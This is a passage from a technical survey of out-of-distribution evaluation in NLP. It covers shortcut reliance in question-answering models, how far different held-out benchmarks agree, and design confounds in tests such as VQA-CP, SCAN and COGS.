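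Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same weakness in models trained on natural instructions. They reworded prompts with synonyms and compared models' scores on the usual pattern for a task with their scores on patterns from other tasks. OLMo-2-7B fell from 85% to 48% on a test of sentiment in tweets, but only from 61% to 46% on an NLI test. Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 33% on the tweets and fell from 84% to 81% on NLI. The planted experiment showed that models can learn such a link, but its drop of about 50 points did not reliably predict how much a given model relies on one after ordinary training.

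## Whether different held-out tests agree, and whether they track shortcut use

Many researchers test a model on one or two OOD datasets and treat a high score as a sign that it generalises. This is reasonable only if other OOD datasets would rank models in about the same order, and if the top-ranked models rely less on shortcuts. Researchers have checked both assumptions, mostly in question answering and NLI, and neither holds reliably.

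### Ranking models by OOD score and by shortcut use

Štefánik and colleagues compared ten question-answering models, all fine-tuned only on SQuAD. Five were among the thirty most downloaded on Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the other five. They ranked the ten by exact match on five OOD datasets, and then by reliance on five shortcuts known from earlier studies.

| Shortcut | What the model assumes |
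|---|---|
| Question-word distance | The answer is close to a word from the question |
| Shared words | The answer contains words from the question |
| Keyword match | The answer contains rare words from the question |
| Entity match | The answer is the first name of the right type, such as the first person mentioned for a "who" question |
| Answer length | The answer has a certain number of words |

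To measure how much a model relies on a shortcut, Štefánik and colleagues used the method of Mikula and colleagues, which splits SQuAD's validation questions by whether the shortcut works on them. They score the model on 100 random samples of 800 questions from each part and set aside the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores for each. They then subtract the highest remaining score on the harder part from the lowest remaining score on the easier part. This gives a cautious estimate of the gap, which they express as a percentage of the model's accuracy.

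Kendall's τ (tau) measures how well two rankings agree. It is based on the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the number that they put in opposite orders (D). If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if two rankings order five of those pairs differently, τ is (40 − 5) / 45, or 0.78.

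The next table compares each dataset's ranking of the models with their average rank over the five shortcuts, where the model that relies on them least comes first. The pair counts are calculated from the ranks that Štefánik and colleagues published and exclude tied pairs, for which the published τ includes a small correction.

| Ranking by score on | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in opposite orders | τ, all five shortcuts | τ, question-word distance only | τ, answer length only |
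|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 40 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| AdversarialQA | 39 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| NewsQA | 38 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| SQuAD validation set | 37 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| SearchQA | 27 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Natural Questions | 24 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.29 | −0.47 |

The paper gives conflicting values for two of these datasets: 0.81 for TriviaQA and 0.76 for AdversarialQA in a figure, but 0.87 and 0.78 in a later table. The table is probably wrong, because recalculating from the published ranks gives the figure's values.

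Štefánik and colleagues conclude that some OOD datasets track shortcut use much better than SQuAD's own validation set does. The pair counts don't support "much better", since NewsQA reverses only one pair fewer than SQuAD, and TriviaQA two fewer. One of TriviaQA's four reversals comes from two models that score nearly the same on it (47.98 and 47.90). The contrast with SearchQA and Natural Questions is more convincing. For ten models, the τ of two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the results for these two datasets could arise even if they had nothing to do with shortcuts.

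A poor choice of dataset can therefore lead to a poor choice of model. T5-Large scores highest on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, but its accuracy drops by an average of 4.65% where a shortcut doesn't work, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-Large, the least reliant model. T5-Large's drop is 29% larger, although the paper's text gives 23%. About three quarters of the difference comes from answer length, which is weak evidence of a shortcut because Mikula and colleagues found that questions with long answers were also harder for human annotators, and that most models' gaps on this feature were similar to people's.

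The shortcut rankings also disagree with one another. Of the ten models, XLM-RoBERTa-Large relies least on shared words and answer length, and most on keyword match. The rankings for question-word distance and answer length put 24 pairs of models in the same order and 21 in opposite orders (τ = 0.07). No OOD dataset could match both rankings closely, so a high τ with the average mostly reflects agreement on some shortcuts and obscures disagreement on others.

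### What "AdversarialQA" refers to

Štefánik and colleagues cite Jia and Liang for AdversarialQA, which would make it adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. But they also trained a model on AdversarialQA, and adversarial SQuAD is a test set. Mikula and colleagues, whose methods the study reuses, describe AdversarialQA as a dataset that people wrote to defeat a SQuAD model. They credit it to Jia and Liang in one place and to *Beat the AI* (2020) in another, and the second credit is almost certainly correct.

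For *Beat the AI*, people wrote questions to defeat one of three models, BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa. On the questions written against BiDAF, BiDAF scored 5.5 F1, a RoBERTa model 73.2 and non-experts 78.5. These questions can be difficult for any reason, whereas adversarial SQuAD targets word matching. We therefore can't tell from the τ of 0.76 whether adversarial SQuAD ranks models by their use of shortcuts.

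### The same shortcuts in different datasets

An OOD test can miss a shortcut if the shortcut also works on the new data. Štefánik and colleagues checked for this by training RoBERTa-Large on each of the OOD datasets and measuring its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts.

| Training data | Average drop where a shortcut doesn't work |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 3.2% |
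| Natural Questions | 3.2% |
| TriviaQA | 15.3% |
| SearchQA | 16.2% |

The model learned some of the same shortcuts from every dataset. When used as a test, TriviaQA gave the ranking closest to the shortcut ranking, but a model trained on it relied on the shortcuts nearly five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. A dataset's value as a test is therefore a poor guide to its value as training data.

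The figures for TriviaQA and SearchQA probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers measured reliance using SQuAD questions, which were unfamiliar to these models, and a BERT model trained on TriviaQA scored only 36.3 on SQuAD in Talmor and Berant's comparison. A five-point gap is a drop of 5.6% for a model that scores 90 on the easier questions, but 12.5% for one that scores 40. Lower scores could therefore roughly double the percentage, but they can't explain a fivefold increase. Unfamiliar wording may also widen the gap in points, because a model that struggles with SQuAD may struggle most with its harder questions.

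Mikula and colleagues had already found that OOD scores and shortcut use can rise together. They applied methods for reducing shortcut use to BERT-Base and tested it on AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. One method, confidence regularisation, trains a model to be less sure of its answers to questions that a shortcut solves. When they used it against the question-word distance shortcut, average F1 on the three datasets rose by 2.8 points, but reliance on the shortcut rose by 1.1 points. Another method, LearnedMixin, trains a model together with a second model that uses the shortcut, so that the first relies on it less. It reduced reliance the most on average but lowered OOD F1 by an average of 5.3 points. A researcher who looked only at OOD scores would have preferred confidence regularisation and might have credited the gain to reduced shortcut use.

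### How much of the agreement comes from accuracy on SQuAD?

Štefánik and colleagues measured shortcut reliance on SQuAD's validation set, so their measure is tied to ordinary SQuAD accuracy. If a shortcut worked on 80% of the questions and every model got 95% of those right, a model with 90% overall accuracy would get 70% of the remaining questions right, and a model with 85% would get 45% right. The more accurate model would always have the smaller gap, so ranking models by accuracy or by shortcut reliance would give the same order. Real models differ on both parts of the data, so the link is looser, but it probably accounts for some of SQuAD's τ of 0.70. It could also raise the τ of any OOD dataset on which models that are good at SQuAD do well.

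A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities agree after allowing for a third. For Kendall's τ, with an OOD ranking A, a shortcut ranking B and a ranking Q by SQuAD accuracy, it is

[τ(A,B) − τ(A,Q) × τ(B,Q)] / √([1 − τ(A,Q)²] × [1 − τ(B,Q)²]).

For TriviaQA, the three values of τ are 0.81, 0.76 and 0.70, which give a partial correlation of about 0.6. The published ranks also give about 0.6 for NewsQA, 0.5 for AdversarialQA, 0.2 for SearchQA and zero for Natural Questions. So accuracy on TriviaQA, NewsQA and AdversarialQA seems to carry some information about shortcut use that SQuAD accuracy lacks, but ten models are too few to say how much.

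The study also covers only known shortcuts. The researchers examined seven and kept the five that were significant for most of the models. All ten models are BERT or similar models from the same period, so the results may not hold for current large language models, which are trained on far more varied data.

### Question-answering datasets can agree very well

In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) report much closer agreement than we would expect from the results on Natural Questions. They compared 20 modelling approaches (model designs and training procedures) on 32 datasets, training each approach afresh on each dataset and testing it on held-out questions from the same dataset. They call the agreement between two datasets' rankings of the approaches "concurrence" and treat a τ above 0.8 as high. SQuAD's concurrence was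 0.87 with NewsQA and 0.84 with Natural Questions.

Among the ten SQuAD-trained models, by contrast, τ between the published ranks on SQuAD and Natural Questions is only 0.13. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues trained their models on Natural Questions before testing on it, so those models had learned its format. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that markers between sections in SearchQA's passages, and references within those of Natural Questions, disrupt models trained only on SQuAD. Such a test may measure robustness to unfamiliar formatting more than reading ability.

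The range of models probably also affects how well the tests agree. The 20 approaches date from 2016 to 2020 and include systems from before BERT, so some are far better than others on almost any dataset. The ten SQuAD-trained models score between 81.0 and 89.3 on SQuAD, and six are within about two points of each other. Small peculiarities of a dataset can easily reorder models this close.

High concurrence doesn't mean that two tests require the same abilities. Liu and colleagues built an artificial benchmark without any natural-language passages or questions, and it still ranked the approaches much as the human-written datasets did. A model that excels at finding related symbols in a sequence may do well on both. But the bAbI tasks, which use short generated texts about a simulated world, ranked the approaches quite differently from SQuAD.

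### Agreement after removing in-distribution accuracy

Good models tend to score well on many tests, so a correlation between two OOD tests may reflect only how good the models are overall. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tried to remove this effect in NLI. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on small samples of either MNLI or SNLI, then tested each model on the dataset it wasn't trained on and six others. They dropped all examples labelled "neutral", so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

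The table shows results for the largest model of each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs. SciTail comes from science exams, RTE is a general entailment dataset, and WNLI tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. People wrote ANLI's examples to fool NLI models.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
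| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

How well a model seems to generalise depends on the test. OPT 30B gets 86.0% right on MNLI but does no better than guessing on PAWS, where the two sentences in each pair are worded similarly. Which model looks better also depends on the test. OPT and a second model score within two points of each other on SNLI, but OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail and trails by 20 on PAWS.

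To remove the effect of in-distribution accuracy, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning. Let s(t) be its in-distribution accuracy at checkpoint t, and s_d(t) its accuracy on OOD dataset d. They fitted a smooth curve f_d that predicts the second from the first, then calculated the residual

e_d(t) = s_d(t) − f_d(s(t)).

The residual shows how much better or worse the model does on d than its in-distribution accuracy would predict. The partial correlation between two OOD datasets is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their residuals:

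ρ = corr(e_d1, e_d2).

Suppose that at some checkpoint the curves predict 60% on HANS and 65% on RTE, and the model scores 64% and 68%. The residuals are +4 and +3 percentage points. The correlation ρ is positive if checkpoints that beat the prediction on HANS usually beat it on RTE too, and negative if they usually fall short of it on RTE. Awadalla and colleagues calculated a similar residual, called effective robustness, but they compared different models instead of checkpoints of the same one.

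The correlations between test datasets followed no stable pattern. Two datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were no stronger in larger models, and they looked much the same whether the models were trained on MNLI or SNLI. A researcher who sees an unexpected gain on one of these tests therefore has little reason to expect a gain on another.

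This is good evidence against assuming that OOD results carry over from one test to another, but weak evidence about any particular pair of datasets. OPT stayed close to 50% on several tests, where most of the variation must be noise. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so they provide less independent information than their number suggests, and sizeable positive or negative correlations can arise by chance. Comparing checkpoints of one model is also narrower than comparing finished models. Scores on two tests might change differently during fine-tuning and still rank two very different models in the same order.

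### Tests of the same ability that rank models differently

We might expect more agreement between tests designed to measure the same thing. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, checked this for compositional generalisation using 18 splits of four datasets. SCAN and COGS are generated from rules, while people wrote the questions in Spider and GeoQuery. On each split, they trained models using six approaches, from small recurrent networks to the pretrained models T5 and BART.

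The average τ between two splits was 0.22. Repeated runs on the same split with different random seeds reached a τ of only 0.76, so Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold for high concurrence to 0.7. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits met it. Several of those pairs matched a compositional split with a random one, so their agreement probably reflects the models' general quality more than their skill with new combinations.

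The source of the data mattered slightly more than the kind of generalisation. Different kinds of split made from the same dataset had an average τ of 0.38, compared with 0.32 for the same kind of split made from different datasets. Even the simple idea of holding out long examples gave an average τ of only 0.16 across the four datasets. On Spider's length split, T5 scored 35.4% and a recurrent network 12.7%, but on SCAN's length split the recurrent network scored slightly higher, at 15.3% to T5's 14.1%.

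Human-written datasets agreed better with each other (0.54) than generated ones did (0.22), and agreement between the two types was lowest (0.19). Replacing some words with invented strings sharply reduced the pretrained models' accuracy and changed the rankings. Part of these models' advantage on the original splits probably came from words they had learned during pretraining.

Six approaches make only 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes τ by 0.13. On SCAN's "jump" split, five of the six scored below 1%, so their order means very little. Sun and colleagues found no overall relation between how difficult the splits were and how well they agreed, so such cases are unlikely to explain the low average. Their results give no reason to treat a score on SCAN as a measure of general compositional ability.

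### One change in training, opposite results

A change to the training data can also raise scores on one kind of OOD test and lower them on another. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether questions written to fool a model make better training data. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages and received the same basic pay, with a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. Because the assignment was random, systematic differences between the datasets must come from how the questions were collected.

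The researchers then fine-tuned several models on equal numbers of questions from each source. The table shows RoBERTa's exact-match scores after training on about 11,300 questions. The second column of scores comes from a random sample of the questions written to fool BERT, whether or not they did, and the third comes only from those that fooled it.

| Tested on | Ordinary questions | Written to fool BERT | Successfully fooled BERT |
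|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI*, questions against RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| *Beat the AI*, questions against BERT | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| *Beat the AI*, questions against BiDAF | 40.0 | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| Average of 12 MRQA datasets | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |

Training on adversarial questions helped on all three adversarial tests. On 11 of the 12 MRQA datasets, training on ordinary questions worked better than training on successful adversarial ones. The exception is DROP, which makes sense because its creators also accepted only questions that a model got wrong. The 12 datasets are those that MRQA teams received for training or development, and they include DROP and the other two MRQA datasets in the table.

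Kaushik and colleagues found that workers who tried to fool a model wrote a different mix of questions. Among 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT, only 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in an ordinary set of the same size. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers had little reason to ask for them. A model trained on questions that fooled BERT gets less practice with common, easy ones. This would explain why training on the random sample hurt performance less than training on only the questions that fooled BERT.

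The result also complicates the case for training on AdversarialQA. A model trained on it relied slightly less on SQuAD's shortcuts than a model trained on SQuAD did, but it won't necessarily score higher on ordinary datasets. Avoiding a shortcut helps only where the shortcut fails, and an unusual mix of training questions may lower the model's score more than avoiding the shortcut raises it.

### When one OOD score can stand for others

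A simple calculation shows how the same two tests can agree in one study and disagree in another. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of its general quality and a part specific to that test. If general quality has a standard deviation of q across the models, and the specific parts are independent with a standard deviation of s, the correlation between the two tests is

q² / (q² + s²).

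If s is 2 points, the correlation is 0.9 for a varied group of models where q is 6 points, but only 0.2 for a group of similar models where q is 1 point, even though the tests are the same.

This helps to explain why MRQA's systems ranked almost identically on familiar and held-out datasets. The best and worst systems were about 13 F1 points apart on the familiar datasets and 16 on the held-out ones. Each ranking also used an average over several datasets, which cancels out some of the datasets' peculiarities. Differences in general quality are enough to produce such close agreement, so it is not evidence that individual datasets would agree about two similar systems, or that the winners relied least on shortcuts.

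One OOD score can therefore stand in for others when a developer is choosing between models that differ clearly in quality and were trained on similar data, and the model will be used on ordinary text in a familiar format. In-distribution scores will usually lead to the same choice in that case. When two models have nearly the same in-distribution score, or one had an unusual kind of training data, a second OOD dataset could easily reverse their ranking.

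An OOD average is also a poor substitute for measuring reliance on a particular shortcut, because it can hide failures like those Salaudeen and colleagues found. A developer worried about word matching can split the OOD data by whether word matching gives the right answer and compare the model's scores on the two parts. This would show whether the shortcut hurts accuracy as much on the new data as it did on SQuAD. The study of the ten models didn't test this.

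## Design errors in held-out sets meant to differ in one factor

Held-out tests can disagree because each changes things its designers didn't mean to change. A score can also depend on how researchers chose a model's settings, whether the training data contained enough information to work out the answers, and luck in training. Any of these can make a model look better or worse than it is at the ability under study.

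### A reversed test that rewards guessing

People who know that a test reverses a shortcut can score well by doing the opposite of what the training data suggest. This happened with VQA-CP, a benchmark for visual question answering, the task of answering questions about images. VQA-CP comes from VQA v2, a dataset in which most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", so a model can do well on them without using the image. The designers of VQA-CP sorted the questions into 65 types by their opening words, then divided the examples by type and answer so that answers common for a type in training are rare in the test set, and vice versa.

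Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, exploited the reversal of answer frequencies between training and test with a program that ignores the image and everything in the question except its type. It counts how often each answer goes with each type in training, then picks an answer at random, weighted by the inverse of those frequencies. Suppose that, for one type, "yes" is the right answer to 90% of training questions and 10% of test questions, and "no" is right for the rest. The weights for "yes" and "no" are then 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, so the program answers "yes" 10% of the time and gets 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the test questions right.

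The table shows accuracy on yes/no questions. LearnedMixin, the method for reducing shortcut use that Mikula and colleagues also tried, had the best published score in the comparison.

| Method | Questions held out from VQA-CP's training set | VQA-CP test set | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses from training frequencies | 70.1% | 25.9% | 65.6% |
| Guesses from inverted frequencies | 55.4% | 83.3% | 64.1% |
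| Ordinary model | 79.5% | 43.0% | 77.7% |
| Ordinary model with its first choice ruled out | 44.1% | 82.4% | 48.2% |
| LearnedMixin | not reported | 72.8% | 81.2% |

Inverting the answer frequencies lowers accuracy by almost 15 points on questions from the training distribution. Researchers usually missed such losses because they checked ordinary accuracy by retraining their models on VQA v2. That dataset pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common and inverting their frequencies changes little.

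The published methods improve mostly on questions where inverting frequencies would help, although these results don't prove that the methods work by inverting them. LearnedMixin beats the ordinary model by 30 points on yes/no questions, but by less than two on questions whose answer isn't "yes", "no" or a number. Random guessing gets almost none of this second group right, so Teney and colleagues recommend concentrating on it. They also recommend holding out 8,000 training questions so that one trained model can be tested on both distributions. A test with "yes" and "no" equally common for every question type would also help, because inverted guessing would be right only half the time.

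### Choosing settings with the wrong data

Researchers normally use a validation set, separate from the training and test data, to choose a network's settings and decide when to stop training it. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and many researchers used the test set instead. To test the effect, Teney and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for finding the correct answer when the question came with a random image. A penalty weight of 12 gave the best overall test score, raising it from 38.8% to 55.4%, but lowered accuracy on the training distribution from 64.7% to 54.2%. On the harder questions, which matter most, a weight of 5 was better on both distributions, so choosing by the overall test score would have selected the worse model for those questions.

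Choosing settings on in-distribution data avoids this leak but can hide what a model can do. In the original COGS experiments, Kim and Linzen stopped training once a model no longer improved on in-distribution validation data, and their Transformer averaged 35% on the generalisation set. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) reran the original code without early stopping and got 65%, then reached 81% after also changing the learning rate, the scaling of the input representations and one other training setting. The in-distribution score couldn't have guided these choices. Three ways of scaling the inputs all gave 100% on the validation set but between 62% and 80% on the generalisation set.

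In *ReCOGS*, the model that scored 81% overall got 95% on the 18 COGS cases with familiar structures and zero on the three with new structures. Early stopping had hidden the model's ability to handle words in familiar structures, but removing early stopping did not fix its failure on new ones.

Csordás and colleagues could find this out only by looking at the generalisation set, so their 81% is not a clean test score either. They ask dataset designers to supply a separate validation set for each kind of generalisation and a test set that is harder than the validation set. For length, that could mean validating on somewhat longer examples and testing on much longer ones. They also advise choosing models by accuracy instead of loss, the quantity that training minimises. On the COGS and CFQ generalisation data, accuracy and loss rose together because the loss on wrong answers grew by more than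 the loss on right answers fell.

*We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (van der Goot, 2021) points out that researchers use the validation set to choose the best moment in each neural network's training run, which makes validation scores too optimistic for comparing models. Researchers then compare more models on the test set. In a sample of papers from a 2010 conference, half tested fewer than four new models on test data. By 2020, only a quarter did. Van der Goot proposes a fourth split, used only to choose when to stop training. In trials with two parsers on nine datasets, this made no significant difference to the final scores, but it left the validation data usable for comparing and analysing models.

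### What else changes when outputs get longer

Even with the right settings, a drop in score may come from a property that changed along with the one under study. Some of these properties are easy to keep fixed, such as the share of each label in latent-feature splits, but others are harder to notice, such as a misleading sentence always coming last in the passage. In length tests, the decision about when to stop writing is a confound of this kind.

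A model that generates its output one token at a time usually learns to finish with an end marker. If no training output has more than 22 actions, the model may learn to stop by then, even if it could predict the correct next action. Lake and Baroni had found signs of this on SCAN when they forced a network to generate the correct number of actions. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) went further by training some models without an end marker. They compared three conditions on SCAN, and in two of them they cut each output at the correct length.

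| Model and condition | Training outputs up to 22 actions | Up to 26 | Up to 30 | Up to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, stops by itself | 16% | 61% | 60% | 85% |
| LSTM, end marker blocked in testing | 18% | 71% | 80% | 95% |
| LSTM, no end marker in training | 61% | 83% | 90% | 100% |
| Transformer, stops by itself | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Transformer, end marker blocked in testing | 53% | 76% | 78% | 97% |
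| Transformer, no end marker in training | 58% | 82% | 89% | 100% |

The scores in each column come from the same test commands, so they can be compared directly. Most of the Transformer's failure came from stopping at the wrong point. Blocking the end marker during testing barely helped the LSTM trained on up to 22 actions, because learning when to stop had also changed how it processed the sequence. Once the end marker became its most likely next token, its internal state stopped changing, and it tended to repeat the last action or write unrelated ones.

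The original length split has another confound, because it also tests a combination of words that the model has never seen. A command such as "walk around left thrice" needs 24 actions, so none of these commands can appear in a training set limited to 22 actions per command. Newman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the test commands contain this pattern.

Csordás and colleagues separated the two problems. They used a Universal Transformer, which applies the same weights in every layer, and changed it to represent the distance between tokens instead of each token's position from the start. The model still had to predict where each output ended. Its accuracy rose from 21% to 100% when training outputs had up to 26 actions, but only from 2% to 20% when the limit was 22. The change had largely solved the stopping problem, so most of the remaining errors at 22 probably come from the missing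 pattern.

When the output ends matters less in translation. Newman and colleagues trained a Transformer on short German–English sentence pairs and tested it on longer ones. When the training sentences were limited to ten tokens, the model scored 1.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Blocking the end marker raised the score to 4.9, still far below the model's score of about 25 on short sentences.

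### When the output format causes the failure

COGS is meant to test whether a model can work out the meaning of a sentence, but researchers can only score the formula that the model outputs. In these formulas, "x _ 3" stands for the thing named by the word in position 3, counting from zero. The "x _" and the choice of number add nothing to the meaning, but *ReCOGS* traces several of the models' failures to them.

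Names such as "Emma" appear in the formulas without "x _". In the training formulas, a comma comes before "x" 44,846 times but before "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times. A model may therefore output "x" where a name belongs. Deleting "x _" from every formula raised a Transformer's accuracy from 74% to 92% on names that appeared only as subjects in training and as objects in testing.

The numbers cause trouble in long sentences because a model trained only on numbers up to 47 has learned nothing about 48. To test whether this explained the failures on deeper nesting, the researchers joined training examples end to end and renumbered the words, which produced long examples with high numbers but no deeper nesting. Accuracy on nested sentences then rose far above the best published scores, with both LSTMs and Transformers. In Kim and Linzen's own check, an LSTM had done well on long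 ordinary sentences, so length seemed to explain little of its failure. But those sentences came from the training distribution, so they would have contained few numbers that the model hadn't seen.

The hardest COGS case is a subject with a phrase attached, as in "The cake on the table burned". In training, such phrases follow only objects, so they come late in the sentence and their words always have high position numbers. The researchers tried adding several kinds of training examples that move these phrases or introduce related ones.

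| Training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0% | 0% |
| Some objects moved to the front of the sentence | 8% | 19% |
| The same, with "um" inserted in some sentences | 9% | 21% |
| Phrases like "painting the spaceship" added to subjects and objects | 55% | 25% |
| The same, written in the notation for "on the table" | 89% | 83% |

*ReCOGS* attributes the original failure mostly to the numbering. The first two changes only partly support this, since they still leave at least 79% of the answers wrong. The last two work better, but they also show the model that a subject can have a phrase attached, which is much of what the original test was meant to hold out.

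The revised benchmark gives words random numbers and accepts any consistent renumbering of the right answer. This removes an unfair obstacle, but it also removes useful information, because the original numbers indicated word order. The LSTM and the Transformer both scored higher on a version of the new benchmark that kept the original numbers. On subjects with a phrase attached, the LSTM now averages 13% and the Transformer 5%, so the task remains hard.

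### When the training data don't settle the answer

If phrases like "on the table" follow only objects in the training data, a learner could reasonably conclude that subjects can't have them, since many real languages treat subjects and objects differently. It's then hard to call a wrong answer on "The cake on the table burned" a failure to learn, because it reflects a different guess about the language.

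*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) gives a test for whether a training set is fair. It describes a task as a tree of small functions, each of which combines the results of the ones below it. A simple baseline learner knows the shape of the tree and memorises what each function returns for each input. The training set is fair if this learner can solve the whole task from it. It is enough that every function receives each of its possible inputs at least once during training.

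Their small example uses the values true (T) and false (F). The symbol ¬ reverses a value, ε leaves it unchanged, and A ⇒ B is false only if A is true and B is false.

| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | T ⇒ ¬T |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T ⇒ εT |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F ⇒ ¬F |
| F ⇒ εT | F ⇒ εF |

In training, ¬ and ε each occur with both T and F. Once these are evaluated, the training examples cover all four possible inputs to the arrow (T ⇒ F, T ⇒ T, F ⇒ F and F ⇒ T). The baseline learner can therefore answer every test item, though it has seen none of them. If we removed F ⇒ ¬T from training, no remaining example would show what ¬T is, so the answer to T ⇒ ¬T would be undetermined. The DataAlchemy tests that required a model to apply an operation it had never seen are unfair in the same way.

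Geiger and colleagues then built a fair but difficult NLI task. One of its premises is "every tall kid happily kicks every rock", which entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". They trained models on 500,000 such pairs and also gave them the correct relation between each pair of matching phrases, which the baseline learner requires. The baseline learner solved the task perfectly. Four standard networks scored between 47% and 54%, where guessing among the three labels gives 33%. Two networks built to combine the premise and hypothesis phrase by phrase scored 80% and 90%. Without the phrase relations, the task is no longer fair, and all the models failed it.

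Fairness in this sense guarantees that one learner can succeed, but the data may still allow other answers, and the baseline learner had the great advantage of knowing the tree. Failing a fair test shows that a standard network lacks a suitable bias towards building up meanings in steps. Geiger and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and blame the networks' architecture.

Some researchers deliberately use training data that fit two rules, as Warstadt and colleagues did, and use the score on the held-out set to see which rule a model adopts. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studies models that classify sequences of brackets. A model may learn to check that the brackets nest properly, or only that there are as many opening as closing ones. The test sequences, such as ")(", have equal numbers of each but don't nest. A score of 100% means the model learned the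 nesting rule, and 0% means it learned to count.

### Identical training, different results

Chance can also affect which rule a model learns. On average, two of the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI gave the same label to 93.1% of the in-distribution examples. The models differed widely on HANS, but only on some kinds of sentence. The table covers examples where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

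| Kind of premise | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped in the hypothesis | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains one model with a new method and one without it, then compares them on swapped subjects and objects. Even if the method does nothing, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 17 × √2, or 24 points. Averaging *n* runs of each reduces this to 17 × √(2/*n*), which is still 11 points for five runs. For a real difference of 10 points to equal two standard deviations, the researcher would need about 23 runs of each.

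McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many settings of the weights that perform equally well on MNLI, and that small chance differences decide which one a model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later supported this. It reports that dividing the 100 models by their scores on the overlap examples gives almost the same two groups as dividing them by region of the loss landscape, a map of the training error for every possible setting of the weights.

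Variation between runs is sometimes smaller. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three training runs in each of 3,264 combinations of a grammatical phenomenon and a training setup. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst run was 0.02, and larger gaps tended to occur where accuracy was lower. In *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), runs agreed closely on an easy version of a rule. On a version close to the limit of what the models could learn, only one of three runs of a diffusion model succeeded, even with the largest training set. On HANS, too, runs hardly differ on the kinds of sentence where the average is close to 0% or 100%. A middling average may therefore combine some runs that learned the rule with others that didn't, so researchers should publish the individual scores.

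### Inoculation by fine-tuning

When a model fails a held-out test, its training data may have lacked such examples, or the model may be unable to learn them. To tell which, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose taking a model trained on the original dataset, training it further on a small number of examples from the harder one, and testing it again on both. They then measure how much of the gap between the two scores has closed. For example, suppose a model scores 80% on the original test and 50% on the harder one. If further training raises the second score to 77% and leaves the first unchanged, 90% of the gap has closed.

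| Harder test | Original test | What Liu and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises to about the original level | Unchanged | The original training data lacked variety |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model has a weakness that a few examples can't fix |
| May rise or not | Score falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their labels or in the cues that predict them |

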